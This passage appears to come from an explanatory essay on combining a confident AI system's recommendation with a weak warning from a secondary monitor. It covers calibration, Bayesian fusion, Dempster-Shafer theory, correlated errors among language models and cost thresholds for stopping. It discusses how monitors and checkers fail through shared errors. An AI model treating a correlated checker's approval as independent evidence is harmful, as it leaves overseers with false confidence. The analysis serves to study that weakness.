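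Choosing the more confident answer is even riskier when confidence is poorly calibrated. In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) had 100 people work with an AI adviser on a simulated robot task. For each judgement, the team's answer was the person's or the AI's, whichever came with higher confidence. Pairing people with a poorly calibrated AI made performance worse. The same group's study of pairs of people, *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, likewise found that the benefit of sharing confidence depended on each person's skill and calibration.

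### An impossibility theorem

Several user studies found that people who received AI advice did not make better decisions when the AI's confidence was better calibrated. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) offers a mathematical explanation. In its model, a decision-maker chooses between two actions, such as stopping and proceeding, without knowing which of two states holds, such as danger and safety. The payoff is better when the action fits the state. Before seeing the AI's confidence, the decision-maker has a confidence of their own, which is higher on average when danger is more likely.

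The key assumption is that a rational decision-maker responds consistently to both signals, meaning that anyone who stops at a given pair of confidence levels would also stop if either level indicated more danger. The theorem is that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated but every consistent policy does worse than the best possible one.

For example, suppose a detector reports either a 10% or a 20% chance of danger, the operator's own concern is either low or high, and stopping is worthwhile whenever the true chance of danger is above 10%.

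| | Detector reports 10% | Detector reports 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's concern low | 4 of 20 dangerous (20%) | 2 of 50 dangerous (4%) |
| Operator's concern high | 6 of 80 dangerous (7.5%) | 18 of 50 dangerous (36%) |
| All cases | 10 of 100 dangerous (10%) | 20 of 100 dangerous (20%) |

The detector is perfectly calibrated, and danger is more common when the operator's concern is high. But the best policy is to proceed when only one of the two signals, the detector's score or the operator's concern, is high, and to stop when both are high or both are low. An operator who treats each signal as a reason for caution would not find this policy. The detector is calibrated only on average over the operator's levels of concern, and when concern is low, a higher score means less danger.

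This can happen even if the AI reports the exact probability of danger given everything it can observe, because the decision-maker may have information that the AI lacks. The theorem holds whether the adviser is a machine or a person. It seems to apply equally to an operator who starts from the primary system's confidence and then looks at the secondary's score. It shows only that such situations exist, not that they are common, and it covers only choices with two actions and two states, made to maximise the average payoff.

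The proposed remedy is to calibrate the AI separately at each level of the decision-maker's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the detector would take the operator's concern as an input and report 20%, 4%, 7.5% or 36%, and the operator could then follow the score. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that perfect calibration of this kind makes an optimal consistent policy possible. If the calibration is only approximate, the loss is at most proportional to the remaining error.

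The remedy requires data from every group. One simple method recalibrates each group separately, and the bound on the number of past cases it needs is inversely proportional to the rarest group's share. If the rarest confidence level occurs in 1% of cases instead of 10%, the bound is about ten times as high. Cases that combine a confident recommendation with a weak warning may be one of these rare groups.

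Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared the theory with 15,063 judgements that 471 people made on four tasks, before and after seeing an AI's confidence. People became more confident as the AI did, whatever they had thought beforehand, which fits the assumption of consistency. The AI's confidence lined up well with people's own only when the task was to recognise cities from photographs, and this was also the only task where people with advice did better than the AI alone. When people judged the period of a painting, advice raised their discrimination from 0.73 to 0.82, but the AI alone reached 0.87. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks differed in other ways and nobody tested the same task with and without the remedy.

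### Changed conditions and rare dangers

Calibration also depends on the conditions under which it is measured. Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained all their models mainly on mathematics. The RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.065 on the 500 mathematics problems to 0.562 on graduate-level science questions, where the model was right only 37.6% of the time. All of that error was overconfidence. The RLCM model did not deteriorate in this way. Its ECE on the science questions was 0.102, so the size of the problem depends on how a system produces its confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists calibration under changed conditions among the open challenges for fast decision models. An attacker may also change the conditions on purpose.

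A change in the base rate is easier to correct, if the operator knows about it. Suppose new wiring halves the odds of a fire in the building where the fire detector's 9% forecasts were once accurate. If the detector reacts to fires and to harmless conditions just as before, its forecasts are now too high. A 9% forecast corresponds to odds of 9 to 91, and halving those gives 4.5 to 91, or about 4.7%. This correction fails if the new wiring also changes how fires register on the detector.

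For rare dangers, there may be too few cases to check calibration. A calibrated primary in the running example would report 99.7% confidence in safety when it recommends proceeding, so about three in 1,000 of those recommendations would involve danger. By chance alone, nearly one in five records of 1,000 recommendations would contain at most one dangerous case, making the system look at least three times as safe as it is. About one in eleven would contain six or more, making it look at most half as safe as it is.

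When danger is rare, serious errors also have little effect on the standard measures. If 1 case in 100 is dangerous, a system that always reports a 1% chance of danger has a Brier score of 0.0099. One that always reports 0% has almost the same score, 0.0100, and its ECE is only 0.01. But the second system would never give an operator a reason to stop, even if an accident were a thousand times as bad as a delay.

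Operators can partly make up for this shortage by staging dangers, for example with dummy pedestrians on a test track. A hundred staged dangers would be enough to estimate the secondary's 40% hit rate to within about 10 percentage points. Collecting a hundred real dangers in normal operation would take about 10,000 cases. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because safe cases are plentiful. A hit rate estimated from staged dangers is reliable only to the extent that they resemble real ones, and it still has to be combined with a base rate from another source.

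## Combining the two signals into one probability

In the running example, a weak warning still matters after the primary has confidently recommended a course, contrary to another assumption behind the case for following the more confident system. The primary's recommendation covers 30 dangerous cases and 9,702 safe ones, so the chance of danger given that recommendation alone is 0.3%. Suppose the secondary's hit rate of 40% and false-alarm rate of 4% stay the same whatever the primary does. It then warns in 12 of the dangerous cases and about 388 of the safe ones. The two signals therefore occur together in about 400 cases, of which 12, or 3.0%, are dangerous.

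The weak warning has raised the risk about tenfold. The primary is still probably right, since 97% of such cases are safe, but an operator who looks only at the 97% will miss the increase in risk.

### The update in odds and log-odds

Bayes' rule gives the same figure by multiplying the odds by one likelihood ratio for each signal:

odds after both signals = odds before × likelihood ratio of the recommendation × likelihood ratio of the warning

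The odds of danger start at 1 to 99. The recommendation occurs in 30% of dangerous cases and 98% of safe ones, so its likelihood ratio is 30/98, or 0.31, which lowers the odds. The warning occurs in 40% of dangerous cases and 4% of safe ones, so its ratio is 40/4, or 10, which raises them. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives 3.06 to 99, a probability of 3.0%. The warning alone would have given 10 to 99, or 9.2%.

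These ratios depend on how often a signal occurs, not on the confidence attached to it. If the secondary gives every warning a confidence score, the ratio for a low-confidence warning is the share of dangerous cases that receive a score at that level, divided by the share of safe cases that do. A low score is evidence of danger whenever this ratio is above 1.

The multiplication assumes that the two systems are conditionally independent. Among dangerous cases, the secondary system must be as likely to warn when the primary recommends proceeding as when it doesn't, and the same must hold among safe cases. Their outputs can still be related across all cases, because both systems respond to danger.

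Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each signal moves the estimate by a fixed amount.

| | Log-odds of danger |
|---|---|
| Before either signal | −4.60 |
| Primary recommends proceeding | −1.18 |
| Secondary warns | +2.30 |
| Total | −3.48 |

A total log-odds of −3.48 corresponds to a probability of 3.0%. The warning moves the estimate almost twice as far as the recommendation does. Most of the primary's 99.7% confidence in safety comes from the base rate, so the recommendation is much weaker evidence than it looks.

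### Other rules applied to the same reports

Sometimes an operator has only the two systems' probabilities of danger, here 0.3% and 9.2%. Several common rules combine such probabilities into one.

| Rule | Combined chance of danger |
|---|---|
| Follow the more confident system | 0.3% |
| Average the log-odds (equal-weight logarithmic pool) | 1.7% |
| Bayes' rule with independent errors | 3.0% |
| Average the probabilities (equal-weight linear pool) | 4.7% |

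Following the more confident primary system is defensible if its estimate already accounts for all the secondary's information. If the primary received the warning and still estimated the danger at 0.3%, an operator who then adjusts that estimate for the warning counts it twice.

The plain average is right if one of the two reports is correct and the operator has no idea which. It is inadequate when the reports rest on separate evidence. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's example, two imaginary analysts start at 5% and learn different facts, which move one to 30% and the other to 40%. The average of their estimates is 35%, but if the two facts are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule gives 84%.

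The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead of probabilities. With weights that add up to one, it treats the two reports as different readings of much the same evidence, so if both give the same probability, the pool does too. It is more sensitive to extreme reports than the plain average is. Suppose the primary is overconfident and reports a 0.003% chance of danger instead of 0.3%. The plain average falls only from 4.7% to 4.6%, while the logarithmic pool falls to 0.17%. Bayes' rule makes the best use of accurate reports, but an overconfident report distorts its result the most, here lowering it to 0.03%.

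Bayes' rule can start from the two probabilities, but it has to remove the base rate once, because each report already includes it:

log-odds after both = log-odds from the primary + log-odds from the secondary − log-odds before either

An operator who forgets the last term counts the rarity of danger twice and arrives at 0.03% instead of 3.0%.

### Optimal weights for yes-or-no detectors

Engineers who design sensor networks face a similar problem, because limited power and bandwidth often restrict each sensor to sending a yes-or-no decision to a central unit. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, survey ways of combining such decisions. The classic one is a rule that Chair and Varshney published in 1986. For a detector with hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the weights are:

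weight of a warning = log(*h* / *f*)

weight of no warning = log((1 − *h*) / (1 − *f*))

*Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) derives the rule for conditionally independent detectors. The likelihood ratio for all their decisions together is the product of the separate ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The central unit compares this sum with a threshold. According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), the central unit needs every detector's error rates, the base rate and the costs to do this. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) applies the rule to a medical alarm, combining several algorithms for detecting sepsis in newborns and including the base rate as another term in the sum.

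In the running example, the primary acts as a detector that "warns" whenever it does not recommend proceeding. Its hit rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 2%. The weights then cover all four combinations of the two AIs' outputs.

| Primary | Secondary | Total log-odds | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends proceeding (−1.18) | No warning (−0.47) | −6.25 | 0.2% |
| Recommends proceeding (−1.18) | Warning (+2.30) | −3.48 | 3.0% |
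| Does not recommend it (+3.56) | No warning (−0.47) | −1.51 | 18.1% |
| Does not recommend it (+3.56) | Warning (+2.30) | +1.26 | 78.0% |

The absence of a warning has much less weight than a warning, because the secondary AI misses most dangers.

Nitzan and Paroush derived a simpler rule for voters who are right with the same probability *p* whichever answer is true. The best weight for such a voter is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This gives 2.20 for a voter who is right 90% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, so one 90% voter outweighs two 70% voters but not three. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for questions with more than two possible answers. A model that does worse than random guessing gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it chose.

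Overall accuracy is a poor weight when danger is rare. In the running example, the primary is right in 97.7% of cases and the secondary in 95.4%. Weights based on these figures give a risk of 0.5%, a sixth of the correct value. The secondary's accuracy comes almost entirely from safe cases in which it gives no warning, so we can infer little from it about how strongly a warning indicates danger.

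Some designs give no weight to a single system that disagrees with the others. *CALM-AH* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects ambivalence or hesitancy in videos of interviews and keeps its initial prediction unless three other systems all disagree with it. On 525 test videos, this rule raised the score from 0.749 to 0.777 on a measure that averages performance on videos with and without hesitancy and gives both kinds of mistake equal importance. Sun and colleagues call the rule a post-hoc heuristic because they designed it after seeing results from earlier entries in the same competition. A similar rule in the running example would ignore the warning, however high its likelihood ratio was.

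### Dempster-Shafer combination

The rules so far require a probability for every outcome. The Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, which Glenn Shafer set out in 1976, lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. A fire detector with a dirty lens could assign 9% to "fire" and leave the other 91% on "fire or no fire", rather than assigning 91% to "no fire". The theory appeals to people who want to distinguish weak evidence of danger from evidence of safety.

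Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each part of one source's belief by each part of the other's. It assigns each product to the outcomes both parts allow, or discards it if the parts contradict each other. It then scales up the remaining products so that they total 100%.

The best-known counterexample comes from Lotfi Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for the R package dst, works through the case. Doctor A thinks a patient has a 99% probability of meningitis and a 1% probability of a brain tumour. Doctor B thinks the probabilities are 99% for concussion and 1% for a brain tumour.

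| | B: concussion (99%) | B: tumour (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| A: meningitis (99%) | Contradiction, 98.01% | Contradiction, 0.99% |
| A: tumour (1%) | Contradiction, 0.99% | Tumour, 0.01% |

A tumour is the only diagnosis left, and scaling raises it from 0.01% to 100%, even though both doctors consider it very unlikely.

One reply is that the inputs are at fault, because each doctor gave the other's preferred diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. With those inputs, Bayes' rule would also lead to the conclusion that the patient has a tumour if the three diseases were equally likely beforehand. If each doctor had given 98% to their own diagnosis and 1% to the other's, the combined probability of a tumour would be only 0.5%.

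Another reply is to discount each source before combining them. If 10% of each doctor's belief is left uncommitted to allow for unreliability, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 47% each and the tumour 1%, with 5% still uncommitted.

Other replies change the combination rule. The dst tutorial shows a network of beliefs that gives the same result as the disjunctive rule, which assumes only that at least one source is reliable. That rule assigns 98% to "meningitis or concussion" without dividing it between the two. *Foundations for a new theory of plausible and paradoxical reasoning* (Dezert, 2002) proposes a different theory for conflicting sources.

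The first reply resolves the example, but real systems do make the doctors' mistake. If a primary reports exactly 100% confidence in safety, later warnings have no effect under either Bayes' rule or Dempster's.

Dempster's rule can also mislead an operator when neither report is extreme in this way. Suppose the operator enters the primary's 99.7% as belief in safety and the secondary's 9.2% as belief in danger, and leaves the rest of each uncommitted. The combined belief in danger is 0.03%, with another 0.3% uncommitted. The warning has almost no effect because the rule treats the whole 99.7% as evidence about this case, even though most of it comes from the base rate.

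### When the two systems err on the same cases

The 3.0% figure holds only if the two systems err independently. The secondary could have an overall hit rate of 40% but warn in only 10% of the dangerous cases that the primary misses, if it warns more often in the dangerous cases that the primary catches.

| Dangerous cases | Number | Warnings if errors are independent | Warnings if errors overlap |
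|---|---|---|---|
| Primary recommends proceeding | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| Primary does not recommend it | 70 | 28 | 37 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40 |

A confident recommendation and a warning now occur together in 3 dangerous cases and about 388 safe ones, so the risk is 0.8%. When an accident is 50 times as bad as a stop, the difference between a 3.0% risk and a 0.8% risk can determine whether to stop.

The general formula needs no assumption of independence:

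odds after both = odds after the recommendation × (share of missed dangers with a warning / share of correct recommendations with a warning)

The final ratio is 2.5 here, down from 10 when the errors were independent. If the secondary warned about only 4% of the dangers the primary missed, the ratio would be 1, and the premise that a weak warning adds nothing would be true.

Dependence can also make a warning stronger evidence of danger. A secondary built to find the dangers that the primary tends to miss might warn in 24 of the 30 missed cases, which would put the risk at 5.8%. Shared false alarms also raise the risk. The primary holds back in 198 safe cases. If the secondary also warned in half of these, fewer of its false alarms would fall where the primary recommends proceeding, and the risk would be 3.9%. With the hit rates and false-alarm rates fixed, the combined risk could be anywhere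 from 0% to about 13%. Separate test results for the two systems are therefore not enough to determine the risk when they conflict.

Shared training data is one cause of dependence. If two models were trained on the same records, and those records contained no pedestrians walking bicycles across a road at night, both may fail when they encounter one. Shared sensors are another cause. A planner and a collision monitor that use the same camera will both miss a lorry when the sun shines into the lens, however different their software is.

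Dependence also arises when one system sees the other's output. Suppose the secondary sees the primary's recommendation first and withholds, at random, half of the warnings it would otherwise have given. The remaining warnings are as strong evidence of danger as before, because correct warnings and false alarms have both halved. But the secondary now warns about only 6 of the 30 dangers the primary missed, down from 12. If it tends to withhold warnings about dangers that look safe to the primary, the remaining warnings become weaker evidence too.

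### Correlated errors among language models

Language models tend to make correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%.

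Models were more likely to make the same errors if they came from the same company, were similar in size or shared an architecture. The more accurate two models were, the more similar their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. This overrated models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers they shared with the grader counted as correct. A checker from the same company as the primary may approve the primary's mistakes in the same way.

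Shared mistakes reduce the value of extra opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

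effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges the result is 2.2, and adding more similar judges could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The difficulty of the sentences explained little of the gap.

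Other studies from 2026 also found correlated errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product descriptions had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than any single member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

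The benefit of using a different supplier is less clear. *SynthAVE* reports a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Rozza and colleagues, who tested nine small models, found no such benefit. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, by 10.3 percentage points if they had a common origin and 11.6 if they did not. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that neither model family, prompt style nor training seed was enough to explain shared errors, although family mattered on one of its datasets. Choosing a secondary from another company is a sensible precaution, but an operator still has to measure how much its errors overlap with the primary's.

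The overlap in the running example is realistic by these standards. When the secondary warns about only 3 of the 30 dangers the primary misses, the two systems' misses have a correlation of 0.40 among dangerous cases, almost the same as the average in Kohli's panel. The comparison is loose because his figure covers all items and his models were classifying sentences rather than looking for danger. Still, it suggests that 3.0% overstates how much such a warning means when both systems are language models.

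Dissent has some value even when models' errors are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and those that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. On many of the questions the majority got wrong, a dissenting model had the right answer, but counting votes could not identify it.

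### Estimating the weights from logged outcomes

The most direct way to deal with dependence between the two systems is to log their outputs and whether each case turned out to be dangerous. The operator can then count how often a warning accompanied a confident recommendation in dangerous cases and in safe ones. These counts reflect shared data, shared sensors and anything else that makes the systems err together.

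The relevant cases are scarce. In the running example, a log of 1,000 cases would contain about three dangers that the primary missed. The chance that the secondary gave no warning in any of the three would be 22% if errors were independent and 73% if it warned in only a tenth of such cases, so a log of this size could not reliably separate the two possibilities. A log of 10,000 cases would contain about 30 missed dangers. If errors were independent, the chance of three or fewer warnings among those 30 would be only about 0.03%. Staged dangers can supply cases faster, but they must include dangers that the primary misses.

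A raw count of shared errors can mislead, because two inaccurate systems will often fail together by chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looks at pairings in which at least one of two models is wrong, and compares how often both give the same wrong answer with the rate expected from each model's own errors. The equivalent for danger detectors is comparing the share of dangers that both systems miss with the product of their separate miss rates. In the running example, if errors were independent, 18 of the 100 dangers would get neither a warning from the secondary nor an objection from the primary. Because the errors overlap, 27 get neither.

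With more than two systems, or with scores instead of yes-or-no outputs, counting every combination becomes impractical. Logistic regression instead estimates a weight for each signal from the log, and the weighted sum gives the log-odds of danger. Because it fits all the signals together, it can give less weight to one that mostly repeats another. But a single weight for each system may not be enough. In the overlapping version of the running example, when the primary does not recommend proceeding, the odds of danger are about 27 times as high with a warning as without one. When the primary does recommend proceeding, they are only 2.7 times as high. To capture this difference, the regression needs an extra term for the combination of the two signals, and estimating that term requires more data.

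Some methods don't need known outcomes. Rozza and colleagues estimate each model's reliability only from how often the models agree. Their procedure guesses each model's reliability, uses the guesses to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, updates the reliabilities to fit those probabilities, and repeats until the reliabilities stop changing. Their proof that agreement can reveal reliability requires at least three informative models and at least three possible answers. Two yes-or-no systems don't provide enough information, because the frequencies of their four output combinations give only three independent numbers for estimating five unknowns (the base rate, two hit rates and two false-alarm rates). An operator with one primary and one secondary therefore needs known outcomes.

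### Experiments with weighted combination

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses logistic regression to combine the judgments of people and AI systems. Each team member's answer enters the regression as a positive or negative number whose size is that member's confidence, and fitting the regression determines how much weight each member gets. In one test, 171 neuroscientists and three versions of Meta's Llama 2 model had to tell the real abstract of a study from one with altered results. The models were more accurate than the people, but adding a person to any team of models improved its accuracy. Without the confidence scores, adding a person no longer reliably improved accuracy.

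Confidence scores did not help in a second test, in which people and image classifiers identified objects in distorted pictures. Teams of people and machines did equally well without the scores, and machine-only teams did better without them. Yáñez and colleagues conclude that the method needs team members whose confidence rises with their accuracy and who make mistakes on different cases. They also warn that a partner adds little to a system that is vastly better than the partner. The language models in the first test date from 2023, so that experiment is of interest mainly for its method.

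A trained combiner can also use features of the answers themselves. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained one on answers from three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using about 3,200 questions with known answers. Its inputs included how similar the answers were in meaning and each model's stated confidence and past accuracy. The best version was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the best single model and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote. Similarity between answers was among the most useful features.

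Weighting answers by confidence helps most when the answers conflict. In *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning*, Olvera, Stamatiadis and Richard (2026) had four models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions about sound recordings, up to 16 times each. They compared a plain majority vote with rules that weight each answer by the probability the model assigned to its own text. When no option received half of the 16 answers, the majority vote was right about 32% of the time, and the weighted rules were right 2.1 to 2.8 percentage points more often. When at least three-quarters of the answers agreed, weighting made almost no difference.

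Taking the most confident answer did worse than every weighted rule, which is evidence against following the more confident source, even when all sources use the same scale. This evidence is limited for an operator with two systems, because each set of answers came from one model, and a planner and a danger detector differ much more than repeated answers do. Olvera and colleagues also tuned two of the weighted rules by trial and error, apparently on the same 1,000 questions, which may have made those rules look slightly better than they are.

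A rule can choose answers well and still produce a misleading probability. Rozza and colleagues tested their method, which they call a jury, on nine models with up to 3 billion parameters and 1,560 questions. It was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the best single model and 63.0% for a majority vote. It was about as accurate as the same rule with weights estimated from known answers. When at least one model gave the right answer but that answer did not get the most votes, the jury was right 55.5% of the time and the majority vote 6.2%.

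The jury's average confidence in its answers was 99.1%, which was far too high, partly because it sampled eight answers from each model and counted them as eight independent pieces of evidence. When the researchers counted each model's eight answers as one piece of evidence, accuracy hardly changed and average confidence fell to 91.7%, still far too high. Overcounting makes the leading answer look more certain without necessarily changing which answer leads, so a test of accuracy alone may not reveal it. Extending the jury's model to allow for shared errors did not improve accuracy either.

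An operator facing a possible accident needs an accurate probability, not just the more likely answer. The operator therefore has to check the combined probability against outcomes, and recalibrate it if necessary, even if each system's reports have already passed the same check.

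## Choosing to proceed, check or stop

Stopping can be the right choice even when a case is 97% likely to be safe. Choosing based on whether safety or danger is more likely works only if stopping by mistake is as bad as proceeding by mistake. Otherwise, the operator has to consider both the probability of danger and how bad each mistake would be.

### The action threshold

The expected cost of an action is its average cost over many similar cases. If *p* is the probability of danger, proceeding in the running example has an expected cost of *p* × 50, while stopping always costs 1. The two are equal at the action threshold:

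action threshold = cost of stopping / loss that stopping averts

Here the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. If the two systems err independently, the risk is 3.0%. Proceeding then has an expected loss of 1.50, compared with 1.00 for stopping, so stopping is the better of the two. If their errors overlap, the risk is 0.8% and the expected loss from proceeding is 0.38, so proceeding is better. (These losses come from unrounded probabilities.) The threshold would reach 50% only if an accident were twice as bad as a stop.

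The formula doesn't specify whose costs count. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) illustrates this problem with invented figures for a clinic that uses AI to help read scans. The AI raises the share of cancers the clinic finds from 72.5% to 80%, and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears from 77.5% to 80%. The expected benefit of the diagnoses more than doubles, from 0.18 to 0.40. But when a doctor using the AI misses a cancer she would have found without it, a review is likely to discover the mistake, and a lawsuit may follow. Hardly anyone notices the cancers she found only because of the AI. When blame and credit are included, the clinic's expected benefit falls to 0.15, less than it had without the AI.

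Blame can shift an operator's threshold in the same way. Suppose the penalty for overriding a warning before an accident is as bad for the operator as the accident. The operator would then lose 100 units in an accident instead of 50, so their personal threshold would be 1%. If the manager instead penalized each stop by 1 unit, the personal threshold would be 4%, and the operator would proceed at a 3.0% risk.

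### What a check is worth

Operators can often check before they decide, for example by taking another sensor reading or running a command on a copy of the system. Suppose a check costs 0.1 units, flags 90% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The operator stops if the check flags the case and proceeds if it does not. A dangerous case then costs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50, or 5.9 units on average, and a safe case costs 0.05. Adding the price of the check gives:

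expected cost of checking = 0.1 + 5.9 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

| Signals | Chance of danger | Proceed | Stop | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, no warning | 0.2% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Recommendation and warning, errors overlap | 0.8% | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Recommendation and warning, errors independent | 3.0% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Proceeding has the lowest expected loss when there is no warning, but once there is one, checking does, at either level of risk. A weak warning often justifies checking even when it doesn't justify stopping.

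The option to check replaces the single 2% threshold with two limits. The operator should proceed if the chance of danger is below 0.34%, stop if it is above 14.5%, and check if it is in between. Because the middle range is wide, the decision is much less sensitive to errors in the probability. An operator who doesn't know whether the two systems' errors overlap can't tell whether the risk is 3.0% or 0.8%, but should check in either case. Given the two systems' hit rates and false-alarm rates, the risk when they conflict cannot exceed about 13%, so no pattern of shared errors would make stopping outright the best choice.

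This depends on the check causing only a small loss. If the loss were 0.5 units instead of 0.1, the lower limit would rise to about 1.2%. The operator should then check at 3.0% but proceed at 0.8%, so they would again need to know how much the errors overlap.

A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. At a 3.0% risk, a flag raises the chance of danger to 36% and a clear result lowers it to 0.3%. These are on opposite sides of the 2% threshold, so the result determines whether to stop. Excluding the price of the check, the average cost is 0.23 with a check and 1.00 without one, when the best choice is to stop. The operator should therefore pay at most 0.77 for the check. That limit falls to 0.29 at a 0.8% risk, and to less than 0.04 with no warning, which is below the check's price.

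The check's 90% hit rate has to apply to dangers the primary system has missed. A check that uses the same camera as the primary may miss them too. At a 3.0% risk, checking is better than stopping only if the check catches more than about 44% of these dangers. Asking the primary system to reconsider may catch too few of them, even if it catches most errors in ordinary tests.

### Delay, reversibility and dangerous stops

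The accident may happen before a check is finished. If the operation continues during the check and the risk is 3.0%, checking loses its advantage over stopping once about half of the accidents would happen before the check ends. Uber's one-second delay before braking was such a check, and it used up time in which the car could have braked. An operator who can pause safely can wait for the result, but any loss from the pause then counts against checking.

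Stops that are easy to reverse cause smaller losses, which lowers the threshold for stopping. If stopping and restarting a factory line caused a total loss of 0.2 units, the threshold would be 0.4%, and even a 0.8% risk would justify a stop. Accidents that are easy to repair raise the threshold. If a backup could restore most of the data that a software agent might delete, the loss might be 5 units instead of 50, and the threshold would be 20%. At a 3.0% risk, the operator should proceed without checking, because the check would lose more than it saved.

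A stop can also cause an accident, as when a car brakes hard in fast traffic. If stopping led to an equally bad accident 1% of the time, its expected loss would rise from 1.00 to 1.50 units, and the threshold, the risk at which stopping and proceeding are equally good, would rise from 2% to 3%. A stop may also come too late to help. If stopping prevented only 60% of accidents, it would avert 30 units of loss in each dangerous case instead of 50, raising the threshold from 2% to 3.3%.

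"Stopping" can cover several actions with different risks. Lehner and Yeo describe a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian and pushed them into a self-driving Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian underneath for about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a safe way to end a journey, but here it was more dangerous than staying still. An operator who plans to stop in response to weak warnings has to estimate the risk of the specific kind of stop in the conditions that produce those warnings.

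### The objection from very large losses

The threshold formula seems to give weak warnings too much weight. As the possible loss grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so a large enough loss appears to make any warning decisive, however weak. Anyone could then stop any operation by describing a terrible enough accident.

A very large loss justifies stopping even without a warning, so the formula does not have quite this consequence. In the running example with independent errors, the chance of danger is 3.0% with a warning and 0.2% without one. The operator should proceed in both cases if an accident is less than about 33 times as bad as a stop, and stop in both if it is more than about 520 times as bad. The warning affects whether to proceed or stop only when the loss is between these figures.

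The range is much narrower for a poor warning. Suppose a detector warns in 4.4% of dangerous cases and 4% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Its warning would change the decision only if an accident were between about 295 and 326 times as bad as a stop. A warning with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 would never change it. If the stakes are so high that stopping seems right even after a worthless warning, the reason to stop is the risk of the operation itself, and the operator should also stop when there is no warning.

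The risk of stopping also limits how far a large loss can lower the threshold for stopping. If stopping causes the same kind of accident 1% of the time, a worse accident raises the expected loss from both stopping and proceeding. As the accident gets worse, the threshold falls towards 1% instead of zero, so a 0.8% risk never justifies stopping, however terrible the accident would be. This limit doesn't apply when stopping is safe, as it may be when the action is to delete old files or send a batch of emails.

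Another reply is that an operator who stops for one weak warning has the same reason to stop for every other warning of that quality. In the running example, this means 400 stops to prevent 12 accidents, or about 33 stops for each accident prevented. If the errors overlap, the figure is about 130. The right comparison is between one accident and all the stops needed to prevent it. Together, those stops can do more harm than the sum of their separate harms, because a service that survives one interruption a month may not survive one a day.

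These replies do not justify ignoring weak warnings of very large losses. The objection describes the correct decision when the warning has a likelihood ratio well above 1, stopping is safe and cheap, and the loss is large but not large enough to rule out the operation altogether. Averages can also understate a loss. A company that one accident would bankrupt cannot make up for it with savings from thousands of smooth operations, so its estimate of the loss should include the end of the business.

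### Fixed rules of precedence

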